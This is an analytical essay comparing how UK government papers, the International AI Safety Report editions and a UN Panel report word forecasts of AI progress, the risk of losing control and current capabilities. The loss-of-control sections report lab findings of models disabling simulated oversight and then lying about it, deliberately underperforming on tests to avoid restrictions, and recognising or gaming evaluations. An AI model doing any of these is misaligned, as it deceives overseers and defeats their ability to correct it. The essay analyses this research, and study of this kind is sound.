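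Annex A instead offers five scenarios for 2030, which it says are not predictions. In one, a company launches a system labelled as AGI and the evidence seems to support the label. In another, called "AI disappoints", developers fail to get far beyond the abilities of 2023 systems. Annex A does not give any of the scenarios a probability. The set is also a poor guide to the range of possible futures, because it leaves out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable" (paragraph 72) to give policymakers difficult cases to work on.

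The most useful statement of the dispute is in paragraph 34, which gives no dates. Some experts thought more computing power, data and money would be enough to take existing designs to AGI. Others thought this approach would reach its limits and developers would need significant advances in model design, algorithms and hardware. Some held views in between. Paragraph 35 lists what could make the current approach falter, such as a shortage of computing power or good training data, or an end to the regular improvement that comes with larger models. This list is more useful to a minister than "2025 to 2070 to never" because it identifies developments to watch.

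### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) keeps that disagreement but omits the dates. It states that experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" (section 2.4), without defining the three speeds. Almost any outcome short of a complete halt would therefore fit one of them, and two readers could look at the same year of progress and disagree about which one it was.

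The main UK paper has a fairly close match for this in its heading "Rapid AI progress is likely to continue for several years". Both statements concern the most advanced general-purpose systems over roughly the same period. In October 2023 the UK government gave its own view that continued rapid progress was "likely", reasoning that progress came from several sources at once, so trouble with one of them was unlikely to stop it. Seven months later the interim edition was worded more cautiously, attributing three views to experts and choosing none of them.

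The highlights of the interim edition's executive summary come closest to ranking the possible speeds of progress. Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". The second view may be weak enough to be compatible with the first, since someone who thinks extremely rapid progress is merely possible can also think a slowdown is the most likely outcome. The highlights attribute both views to experts without endorsing either, and do not indicate how many experts hold each.

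Section 2.4.1 explains why they differ. On one view, larger models had made real advances in understanding and reasoning over the past few years, so more computing power and perhaps moderate new ideas could lead to broadly human-level performance at most mental tasks. On the other view, systems built on deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) lack essential components of intelligence, such as causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible model of the world. Scaling, or training with ever more computing power and data, would not supply these. Human-level AI would then require conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable, and could take many years. Bengio adds that the two views are "not necessarily incompatible", because current systems could reason worse than most people and still be improving with each generation.

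Members of the advisory panel could have a differing view printed at the end of the interim edition. Only the Irish representative, Ciarán Seoighe, did so, objecting that the tone was too negative and that the coverage had gaps. Nobody recorded a dissent about the pace of progress, which isn't surprising, since the wording allowed for any pace and so left little to object to.

The 2025 edition, which the UK government published in January of that year, repeats the three speeds and adds, "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories" (section 1.3). This can mean that some evidence points to each speed. But if the three speeds cover every possibility, the evidence cannot make all of them more probable, because their probabilities must add up to 100%.

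The body of section 1.3 is less even-handed than its summary. The section says that existing training methods "will likely extend model capabilities", although the extent of the improvement is disputed. It also reports "suggestive evidence" from statistical models that sudden large jumps from better algorithms are unlikely but cannot be ruled out. Together, these passages lean towards steady improvement rather than a halt or an abrupt leap. The key findings omit this leaning and say that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid".

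The reports give figures for the inputs to AI much more readily than for its capabilities. The interim edition projects that, on recent trends, developers will train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest models published in 2023. The 2025 edition projects roughly 100 times by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. It calls that growth likely to be feasible, but says the pace will more likely than not become unsustainable after the 2020s. The reports also say it is unclear how such growth translates into better capabilities, so a 10,000-fold increase could occur with any of the three speeds of progress.

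Section 1.3.2 returns to the dispute over whether scaling can produce broadly human-level AI. Much as in the interim edition, "some argue" that it can and "others contend" that it cannot. The interim edition followed the sceptics' case with the point that breakthroughs are rare and might take years. The corresponding paragraph in the 2025 edition ends instead with o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and says that this new kind of scaling "could overcome previous limitations". The 2025 edition still takes no side, but a reader of this paragraph would probably come away expecting faster progress.

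The reports also use different verbs for what companies expect. In the main UK paper, companies "believe" they may succeed this decade, and in Annex A they and others "claim" that AGI is near. In all three editions of the Safety Report, they are "betting" on more computing power. "Betting" is perhaps the most careful of the three words, since it describes how the companies visibly spend their money and leaves open whether they are right.

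### The late arrival of o3

Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. In those weeks OpenAI shared early test results from a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. The text had already been reviewed, and the Chair added a two-page note at the front instead of reopening it. Daggers beside several statements in the text direct readers to the note. One follows "anything from slow to extremely rapid", and another marks the summary of section 1.3.

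In the note, which the UK government printed ahead of the key findings, Bengio calls the o3 results evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". That sentence omits slow progress, one of the three possibilities in the text. He also writes that o3 achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". Named people rarely admit in official assessments that they had expected too little.

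He cautions that there was no public information yet on how o3 performed in real use, especially on open-ended tasks, and none to "confirm nor rule out" major new risks. He says readers should bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

The note was probably the best option available in the time. Saying nothing would have left the edition out of date on the day it appeared, and quietly changing the text would have given governments wording that the reviewers had never seen. The drawback is that the text gives three speeds and the note gives evidence for the faster ones, but readers have to work out for themselves how much that evidence should shift the odds. Someone who quoted the key finding without its dagger would miss the shift altogether.

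### Four scenarios for 2030

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reworded the range in the executive summary of the 2026 edition, writing that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". This is more precise than the earlier formula because it has an end date and measures the possible speeds against the recent trend, so "slow" now means slower than before. The report also gives a possible cause for the slowest path (shortages of data or energy) and for the fastest (AI systems speeding up AI research).

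The wording also changed from reporting other people's opinions ("Experts variously support the possibility") to giving the writers' own judgement ("It is plausible"), although a weak one with no number attached.

Section 1.3 illustrates the range with four scenarios from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and compares each with an earlier technology.

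| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle some longer tasks on a computer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law for computer chips |
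| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, like a human remote worker | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The descriptions are concrete enough that observers in 2030 should be able to say roughly which one came closest, which they could not do with "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The last scenario also brings back something like a date for human-level AI, which the main UK paper had discussed in terms of 2035. However, the two statements are too different to show a change of mind. The 2023 statement gave a probability from surveys, while the 2026 statement called a scenario plausible, a word that could also describe an event with a 10% chance.

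No edition of the Safety Report gives its own ranking of the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues describe all four scenarios as plausible and advise governments to plan for several at once. This approach has some merit, because their evidence on future progress is thin and a minister who saw one scenario labelled "most likely" might prepare for that one alone. But a government with a limited budget needs some idea of the odds, and a list of equally plausible futures could lead it to treat remote and probable dangers alike.

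The same section contains figures that could have helped, from a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from experts in AI forecasting was 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects.

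A difference of 12 percentage points can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent £8 million of damage if progress tripled in speed. The precaution is worth buying at a 20% chance, when the expected saving is £1.6 million, but not at 8%, when it is £640,000. The study asked about an event somewhat different from the OECD's fourth scenario, so its percentages don't transfer directly. Still, the executive summary describes dramatic acceleration as plausible without mentioning that two groups of forecasters thought it improbable.

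In an update at the end of section 1.3 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also write that developments since January 2025 have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the previous edition. This in effect ranks the earlier possibilities in hindsight and puts slow progress last. The comparison would be a stronger test if the 2025 edition had defined "rapid". They do not say whether a year of rapid progress makes the two slower scenarios for 2030 less likely, which a policymaker would probably ask next.

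### Stages without dates in the UN report

The UN Panel's preliminary report, published five months later, groups future developments as "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" without giving years for any group. It gives no date for human-level AI and presents no rival views on when it will arrive.

The last group includes AI agents that improve themselves, with no "may" or "could". On a quick reading, this is the boldest statement about the future in any of the reports. Even in Annex A's imaginary scenario, set close to 2030, the UK government wrote only that tests suggest an AGI-like system "may also be capable of self-improvement". The 2026 edition of the Safety Report mentions AI speeding up AI research as one way progress could accelerate.

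Leaving out "may" makes the list's predictions firmer, but leaving out dates still makes them hard to prove wrong. If no agent has improved itself by 2040, a defender of the list can reply that the long term has not arrived yet. Events could contradict only the order, for example if self-improving agents appeared before something in the short-term group. The Panel's members may have meant the list as a set of possibilities and dropped the modal verbs to keep it short, but readers cannot tell. Readers will also take very different messages from the list depending on whether they think the long term means ten years or 50.

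The Panel's other main statement about pace is its conditional forecast that agents "will soon" manage programming tasks of days or weeks if the recent growth in task length continues. There is a good match for this in section 1.3 of the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues extend a similar trend. They start from tasks of 30 minutes, which systems completed about 80% of the time, and a doubling time of seven months. If the trend continues, they write, AI systems "could" complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. (On the next page the first date becomes 2027–2028.)

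The Panel uses a firmer verb, "will", and a vaguer date, "soon". "Will" is arguably the better verb, because once we assume that the trend continues, the longer tasks follow by arithmetic and need no second hedge. "Soon" is harder to defend. Going from 30 minutes to a 40-hour working week is an 80-fold increase in task length, or a little over six doublings. That would take about 25 months if the length doubles every four months, the Panel's fastest rate, and about 44 months if it doubles every seven.

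The forecast date depends as much on the starting point as on the rate of progress. The usual measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a system completes half the time. The tasks that the same system completes 80% of the time are shorter, so a forecaster who starts from the 50% figure will predict an earlier date for tasks lasting "days or weeks" than one who requires greater reliability. Bengio and colleagues warn that even 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that the test tasks leave out many of the complications of real software work, such as incomplete information.

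The Panel's members undertook to document disagreements between scientists, but their report omits this one, which was among the best known in the field. Readers therefore cannot tell whether specialists doubt that the long-term stage will come at all, as some people interviewed for Annex A doubted that AGI would. The omission does not show that the 40 members agree, since they may have found no wording for a date that all of them could accept, or thought the question a distraction. Annex A comes close to the second view when it states that a focus on AGI "may not be productive" (paragraph 36). The report also words a claim about accelerating progress in three different ways, which a later section compares.

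### Who disagrees, and with which numbers

| Text | Who disagrees | Over what | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK main paper, 2023 | Surveyed machine learning researchers; "many, if not most, other researchers" | Whether human-level AI is near | Over 10% by 2035; "within twenty years" for the other side, with no percentage |
| Annex A, 2023 | Experts consulted, including several at frontier laboratories | Whether and when AGI will arrive | "2025 to 2070 to never"; 5–10 years at some laboratories; 50% by 2040–2068 in surveys |
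| Safety Report, interim 2024 | "Some experts" and "other experts" | Whether progress will slow or become extremely rapid | None for pace |
| Safety Report, 2025 | Unnamed experts | The pace of progress; whether scaling can lead to human-level AI | None for pace |
| Safety Report, 2026 | AI forecasting experts and superforecasters | Whether six years of progress will fit into two | 20% and 8% |
| UN report, 2026 | Nobody | No dispute about dates reported | Task length doubling every four to seven months; no date for human-level AI |

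## How do the reports word the risk of losing control of AI?

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. In October 2023, the UK government said repeatedly that experts disputed this risk. In July 2026, the UN Panel said that the risk was growing and mentioned no dispute. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that experts had come to agree, because the reports don't all use "loss of control" in the same way, and some of their firmest sentences are about missing safeguards rather than how likely the danger is.

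### Two ways to lose control

The section on loss of control in the UK government's main paper describes two ways people could lose control of AI. They could hand over more and more decisions until it became too difficult to take them back, or AI systems could act to reduce human control, for example by hiding what they were doing or preventing anyone from shutting them down. The paper adds that it would probably be easier for systems that already hold a lot of control to gain more.

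People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system resisting them, as companies adopt AI because it is cheaper than people or does the work as well as they do, and users trust it too much. In a survey cited in the main paper, 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, restoring human control becomes more expensive, and society might see the problem and still fail to stop it, as with climate change. The UK government states part of this without hedging, writing that organisations "are already deploying misaligned AI systems". Its examples include recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. It does hedge its prediction that AI "may increasingly steer society" against society's long-term interests.

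The Safety Report's definition of loss of control focuses on the outcome. The 2025 edition, published by the UK government, describes hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" (section 2.2.3). The corresponding chapter of the 2026 edition instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible" (section 2.2.2), though that edition's executive summary keeps the older wording.

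*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, adopts the newer definition because it limits the term to cases that pose a catastrophic or existential risk. This definition excludes some cases that the 2025 one covers, but it fits others better. Suppose an AI system had spread through a country's power grid, and engineers could remove it only by switching off the grid for months. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but at an enormous cost, so the case fits the 2026 definition better. If the system had instead copied itself to unknown servers, engineers might not know how to find it, but a lucky search could end the problem at little cost, so that case fits only the 2025 definition.

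In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues restrict the 2026 chapter to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. They call the gradual version, in which people hand over too much control, "passive" and leave it to a separate section on human autonomy (2.3.2), which only partly covers such scenarios. So the "many experts" of 2023 were disagreeing about both versions, but those in the 2026 chapter are disagreeing mainly about the active one. Someone who expects people to hand over too much control, but doubts that AI systems will ever resist them, would have been worried about loss of control in 2023 and might count as a sceptic in 2026.

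The European Union uses a much wider definition. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If one shutdown command in a hundred failed, that would arguably qualify, even if an engineer could always cut the model's power.

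The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not define loss of control. It writes of losing control of "one or more AI agents" (section 2.6), which could mean an agent that deletes a company's files before somebody stops it or one that nobody can ever stop. In section 2.4 it uses "control" in an unrelated sense, warning that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards, in which case control passes to other people. Small, temporary losses of control are far more likely than permanent ones, and far less disputed, so a statement about "the risk" is hard to interpret if it could refer to either.

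### "Many experts" on both sides in 2023

The main UK paper says that many experts consider loss of control very unlikely, and that some argue attention to the risk distracts from present harms. But it also says that many experts are concerned that loss of control is "a real possibility" and could be permanent and catastrophic.

The two opinions are less opposed than the word "however" suggests. A 1% chance of a permanent catastrophe is both very low and a real possibility, and few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The sentences don't show whether the groups disagree about the probability or only about how much to worry about it.

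The paper's wording also changes how large each group seems. The short summary that opens the section says "some experts" are concerned, although that sentence is specifically about AI systems that seek influence. The conclusion instead uses "some" for the sceptics, saying "Some think this is very unlikely" or that general AI agents would be easy to control if they existed. This was probably unintentional, but an official who quoted the opening summary and one who quoted the conclusion would give their ministers different impressions of which side was larger.

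The UK government sets out two requirements for the active version of this risk. An AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals that the developers never intended. The paper reports that some researchers doubt anyone can assess how plausible such hypothetical scenarios are, while others see this one as the default result of the current direction of AI development. The first group thinks nobody is in a position to know, which is different from calling the scenario improbable and is also an objection to confident reassurance.

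The paper describes early signs of ability in manipulation, hacking and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help). The government judges these "not sufficient to pose significant risks" and notes that some people think AI will probably never develop the necessary abilities. The section ends by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". This means only that it has not happened and that people argue about it, not that it is likely or unlikely. But because the phrase comes last on the subject before the conclusion, it leaves a fairly sceptical impression.

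### What an existential threat would require

In Annex A, the UK government considers one possible result of losing control, an existential threat, rather than loss of control in general. In the executive summary, as quoted earlier, it finds "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat and reports that "many experts" think it "highly unlikely". It then lists three things the threat would require. AI systems would have to develop faster than the measures meant to contain them, take charge of critical systems and be able to stop people from switching them off.

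A list of requirements like this tends to make an event look improbable, even when meeting one requirement makes the others more likely. A system capable enough to outpace people's countermeasures would probably also be good at avoiding the off switch. If each of the three requirements had a 10% chance of being met, the chance of all three could therefore be much nearer to 10% than to the 0.1% it would be if they were independent.

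The list also matches only part of Annex A's own analysis. In paragraph 89, the UK government describes three ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Only the one in which a misaligned system pursues a harmful goal requires the AI to avoid being shut down. In another, intense competition leaves one company's model controlling several key systems, or underlying the models that control them, and these systems then fail in unexpected ways. In the last, people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend on it irreversibly. They could still shut it down, but doing so would cause too much harm. Someone who read only the executive summary would therefore think an existential threat had to meet more conditions than it does under paragraph 89.

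Paragraphs 90 to 94 are more useful to a government because they break the dispute into parts. Experts disagreed about whether dangerous abilities could arise only by design or might also emerge unplanned. They held opposing views on whether developers could build reliable shutdown systems. There was some agreement, however, on which characteristics were the riskiest:

- acting autonomously
- evading shutdown or oversight
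- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, such as behaving differently in training and in real use
- self-improvement

A government can monitor for these without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is, although the annex warns that there were no universally agreed tests for them.

The annex also contains a forecast that the debate is "unlikely to be resolved soon" (paragraph 88). The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, published more than two years later, suggests that the forecast was right.

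### How the Safety Report divides opinion

In the highlights of the interim 2024 edition, Bengio lists "society losing control over general-purpose AI" among the risks that could emerge as capabilities advance, and describes the likelihood as "debated among researchers". He explains that researchers often disagree because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast capabilities will advance.

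A researcher may think loss of control is unlikely because they expect governments to require strong precautions. That opinion would no longer apply if a minister used it as a reason not to require them. The main UK paper and Annex A report that many experts think the risk is very unlikely, but neither says whether those experts assumed governments would act.

The 2025 edition describes the range of expert opinion in more detail. It says that opinion "varies greatly". Some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because it would be so severe. In the edition published by the UK government, the same chapter reports "modest advancement" since May 2024 towards abilities that could undermine control, and adds that the abilities needed would significantly surpass those of systems at the time.

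In the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues repeat that opinion "varies greatly" but describe only two groups: experts who consider the scenarios implausible, and experts who consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". They no longer list separately the experts who think loss of control is likely. The description of the second group is broad enough to include these experts, and nothing in the chapter suggests that they changed their minds.

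The 2026 edition's group of experts who think the risk merits attention is also broad enough to include people who think the risk is small. An expert who has consistently put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 1% would probably be among the many in the 2023 paper who thought the likelihood very low. The same expert would belong to the 2026 group, because a 1% chance of something that severe plainly merits attention. A reader who compared the two texts could therefore conclude that the expert had changed their mind, when only the way the texts group experts had changed.

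The 2026 chapter explains the sceptics' views better than the earlier texts do. Some sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add a third requirement to the two in the 2023 paper, that people must deploy such systems in settings that give them the access and opportunity to cause harm. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has far more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does. The risk therefore depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make, which is another reason experts who agree about the technology can disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

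### What changed in the evidence by 2026

Most of the new material in the 2026 chapter comes from laboratories. Researchers found that models could disable simulated oversight and then make false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognising tests and at finding loopholes in them.

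Bengio and colleagues caution that these behaviours were rudimentary and appeared in specific laboratory settings, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Systems at the time could not work autonomously for long periods. They lost track of longer tasks, often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Loss of control would require systems to combine several abilities over a long time outside the laboratory, which was "beyond current systems".

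The executive summary is even firmer, stating without a "probably" that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". But according to the next sentence, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which "could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected". This weakens the first sentence, because if models can recognise a test and behave differently, a test that finds nothing dangerous is less reassuring than it used to be. The firm sentence may well have been correct, since systems that fail at long tasks in ordinary use are unlikely to be hiding the ability to do them. But it was inferred from tests that Bengio and colleagues themselves considered less reliable than before, so a hedge would have been justified. The point that models usually got caught has a similar weakness, because researchers can report only the attempts they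 detect.

The chapter's passage on evidence gaps is more cautious. There is "still insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's abilities and tendencies would develop into a risk of loss of control. This 2026 wording is more even-handed than Annex A's similar phrase from 2023, "insufficient evidence to rule out", which leaves the burden of proof with people who dismiss the threat.

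The 2026 executive summary states that current systems could not cause loss of control, but it does not mention that experts disagree about whether future systems might. It does report that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will replace. The summary came out five months before the UN report.

### What the UN report says about the risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes its most direct statement in section 2.6, on AI agents. It writes that as systems gain more agency, the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly". The sentence has no modal verb and isn't attributed to "some experts", so it is the Panel's own view, stated firmly. But it describes only how the risk changes, not how large it is. A risk that rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 has grown a hundredfold and is still small. Most sceptics could therefore probably accept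 the sentence while still thinking the risk is low.

The same section contains the report's only explicit statement about likelihood. AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies, and some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this "also increases the likelihood of loss of control", because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control. The Panel attributes the prediction of faster progress to "some forecasters" but states the effect on loss of control in its own voice. Again, it does not indicate how likely loss of control was to begin with.

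The Panel writes in its executive summary that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a weak claim, since few complex technologies come with such a guarantee. The rest of the sentence makes a stronger claim, which implies the first, that evidence is accumulating of agents already violating instructions. However, people may still be able to stop an agent that violates instructions, and the Panel does not discuss how often such violations lead to a loss of control.

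In the most alarming phrase of its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel follows this immediately with the example of misuse by novices, in areas such as fraud, hacking and biotechnology, and only then turns to control over autonomous systems. The phrase therefore covers several dangers, and quoting it as the Panel's verdict on loss of control would make it more specific than it is. The Panel does not say what it counts as catastrophic, and its findings do not use the words "extinction" and "existential", which were prominent in the debate of 2023.

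Loss of control, or the difficulty of keeping control, also comes up in sections 2.1, 3.4 and 3.7, where the Panel mentions no expert who doubts the risk. The Panel also does not state, as the main UK paper and the Safety Report do, that current systems lack the necessary abilities. The executive summary lists general limitations, such as poor reliability and trouble with complex or multi-step projects, but does not relate them to loss of control. Leaving out the statement about current systems may matter more to a reader than leaving out expert doubt, because that statement would give a minister a rough idea of how urgent the risk is, while hearing that experts disagree would leave the minister uncertain.

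The Panel's list of evidence gaps (section 4.1) doesn't cover the subject either. Its seven entries are:

- effects on productivity and the wider economy
- effects on jobs
- malicious use of chemical and biological technologies
- the environment
- the global supply chain for AI
- the effectiveness of governance instruments
- effects on individuals and society

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduces these as "example areas" in which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions, so the absence of loss of control from the list does not show that the members think the science is settled. The omission is still surprising, because the 2026 edition of the Safety Report was available to the Panel and has a whole passage on what researchers do not know about this risk, including how capable a model would have to be before it was dangerous enough to require precautions.

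### Likelihood and missing safeguards

Much of the Panel's firmest wording concerns safeguards. The claim that nobody knows how to prevent loss of control is easy to confuse with the claim that it is likely, but either can become stronger while the other stays the same. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a sufficiently capable AI system will ever try to escape human control, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail if it did. The overall risk is 1%. If better tests showed that the safeguards would fail 90% of the time, the risk would rise to 1.8%. A sceptic could accept those test results and still call the danger very unlikely. The risk could also rise with no change in the safeguards if companies gave AI systems more access to important infrastructure.

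| Text | On likelihood | On means of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK main paper, 2023 | "very low" to many experts, "a real possibility" to many others | Preventing unintended goals is "an unsolved technical research problem" |
| Annex A, 2023 | An existential threat is "highly unlikely" to many experts | Necessary approaches are "currently not well developed" |
| Safety Report, interim 2024 | "debated among researchers" | Technical methods for reducing AI risks "all have limitations" |
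| Safety Report, 2025 | Opinion "varies greatly" | Managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation" |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Opinion "varies greatly" | Alignment "remains an open scientific problem" |
| UN report, 2026 | The risk "grows significantly" with agency; no level given | Reliable methods for retaining control "are lacking" |

The wording on safeguards changed much less than the wording on likelihood. In 2023, the UK government already described preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals as an unsolved research problem. In 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed ensuring that AI agents behave as intended and remain controllable among "unsolved problems" (section 3.4). The two statements are nearly the same and similarly firm, though the Panel's focuses more narrowly on agents. The Panel's claims about safeguards stand out more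 because sceptics' views no longer appear next to them.

The one real difference over safeguards concerns how well people can spot trouble. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models which misbehaved typically failed in basic ways or got caught. The Panel wrote in July that current oversight mechanisms "are unable to adequately manage" the risk and lack robust coverage for cases such as models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Both can be true, because overseers may catch clumsy attempts and miss sophisticated ones. But the two passages encourage different conclusions, and neither includes an estimate of how many attempts go unnoticed.

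The 2023 texts also recorded a dispute about whether safeguards would ever work. The main UK paper's conclusion reported that some experts thought general AI agents would be easy to control. In Annex A, the UK government reported opposing views on whether several measures, including tripwires and shutdown systems, were technically feasible. The UN report does not include the optimistic view. The Panel's statement that reliable methods "are lacking" describes the present, however, so it does not rule out that engineers will develop them in time.

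### Did the dispute narrow, or did the reports stop describing it?

The change between 2023 and 2026 may partly reflect evidence that brought the experts closer together. In 2023, some people argued that AI would probably never develop the abilities that loss of control requires. By early 2026, researchers had seen rudimentary forms of several of these abilities in laboratories, which made it hard to maintain that AI systems would never deceive their overseers or recognise when they were being tested. A sceptic could still argue that these behaviours would never become reliable enough, or combine well enough, to defeat determined people, and the 2026 chapter reports such arguments.

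This reading makes the timing harder to explain. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that expert opinion varied greatly, so new evidence would have had to settle a long-running argument in under five months to explain why the UN report does not mention the sceptics. The sources that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites in section 2.1 for deception, recognition of tests and deliberate underperformance all date from 2024 and 2025, so Bengio and colleagues could have used them too. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came too late to influence the wording. No report in the series states that there are now fewer sceptics, as one would expect if the dispute had noticeably narrowed.

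The other explanation is that the dispute continued and the Panel did not report it. Section 3.4 of the UN report supports this, because the sentence that introduces loss of control cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which describes the disagreement at length. The Panel also reported disagreement on other subjects. In section 3.5, it writes that some experts associate recent events in elections with AI-enabled interference, while others contest that characterisation. A clause such as "although experts disagree about how likely this is" would have taken less than a line, so lack of space is not a convincing reason for the omission.

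The Panel has a reasonable defence for not reporting disagreement. The sceptics mainly dispute how likely loss of control is, and the Panel never says how likely it is. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can still agree that it grows as agents gain autonomy, that nothing guarantees agents will obey, and that better methods of control are needed. If the members kept to statements that most specialists would accept, they may have thought there was no disagreement to report. Keeping to such statements would also have been a sensible way for 40 people with different opinions to agree on a text.

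The defence works for the individual sentences but not for the whole report. A reader who learns that a risk is growing, that methods of control are lacking and that the outcome may be catastrophic will form some estimate of how likely it is, and nothing in the text would correct an estimate that is too high or too low. The Panel's task was to document disagreements as well as consensus, and the likelihood of losing control of AI was one of the main things experts disagreed about. Judging by the texts, the second explanation better accounts for the missing sceptics, even though the laboratory findings did weaken some of their arguments. It partly applies to the Safety Report too, because a government official who wanted to know in 2026 how divided the experts were would have had to read past the executive summary to section 2.2.2.

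## How firmly do the reports say what current AI systems can do?

A government must know what existing systems can do before it can judge how urgent a risk is. The reports hedge about this as well as about the future, even though researchers can test existing systems. One reason, which Bengio gives in the interim 2024 edition (section 2.2), is that researchers never observe a capability directly. They see what a system does in particular circumstances and infer from many such cases what it can do. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about what the system can do.

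### Reasoning or memorisation?

In the main paper's section on limitations, the UK government describes an "ongoing debate" over whether frontier AI performs well because it can reason generally or because it combines memorised material with simple rules of thumb. It gives evidence for both views. Models had responded appropriately to new questions, and Google's language model PaLM could explain why new jokes were funny. But models did worse when questions were reworded to be less like their training text, and they often solved complex problems with shortcuts that would fail on similar ones.

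The difference matters in practice. A student who has memorised past exam papers may get the same mark as one who understands the subject, but only the second will cope with a new kind of question. The government left the debate open, referring to models' "uncertain ability to generalise to new contexts". The passage usefully shows what evidence would help settle the debate, such as results on new or reworded questions.

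In section 2.2.2 of the interim edition, Bengio puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, notes that the field often fails to define it well, and writes that the extent of genuine reasoning "is contested". But he also reports a "general consensus" that AI fell short of human-level reasoning. Sceptics could cite a model that had learned from the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" but could not automatically answer who the ninth chancellor was. On the other side, Anthropic's Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on a set of science questions that researchers wrote after its initial training, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

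The 2025 edition, published by the UK government that January, reduces the debate to one sentence about one model, OpenAI's o1. Section 1.1 reports that o1 scored 83% on qualifying exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, while the company's GPT-4o scored 13%. It adds that the extent of o1's reasoning capabilities "remains unclear", but does not say what else might explain the result.

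In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use "reasoning systems" as the ordinary name for models like o1. This makes it harder to ask whether the models reason, because a reader can easily mistake the name for a finding. The edition still reports some doubts, but the dispute has moved from whether AI systems reason to how widely they can. Accuracy on maths problems could fall significantly when researchers inserted irrelevant information (section 1.2), and experts disagreed about whether the recent gains would extend beyond mathematics and programming (section 1.3).

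The July 2026 executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science" among improving capabilities. The two previous editions of the Safety Report applied "expert-level" to test performance and questions instead of reasoning. According to the 2025 executive summary, AI had reached "expert-level performance in some tests and competitions". According to the February 2026 one, it excelled at "answering expert-level questions". A correct answer to such a question is evidence of expert reasoning, but a system that had memorised a similar solution could give the same answer. The Panel does not mention this possibility beside its claim.

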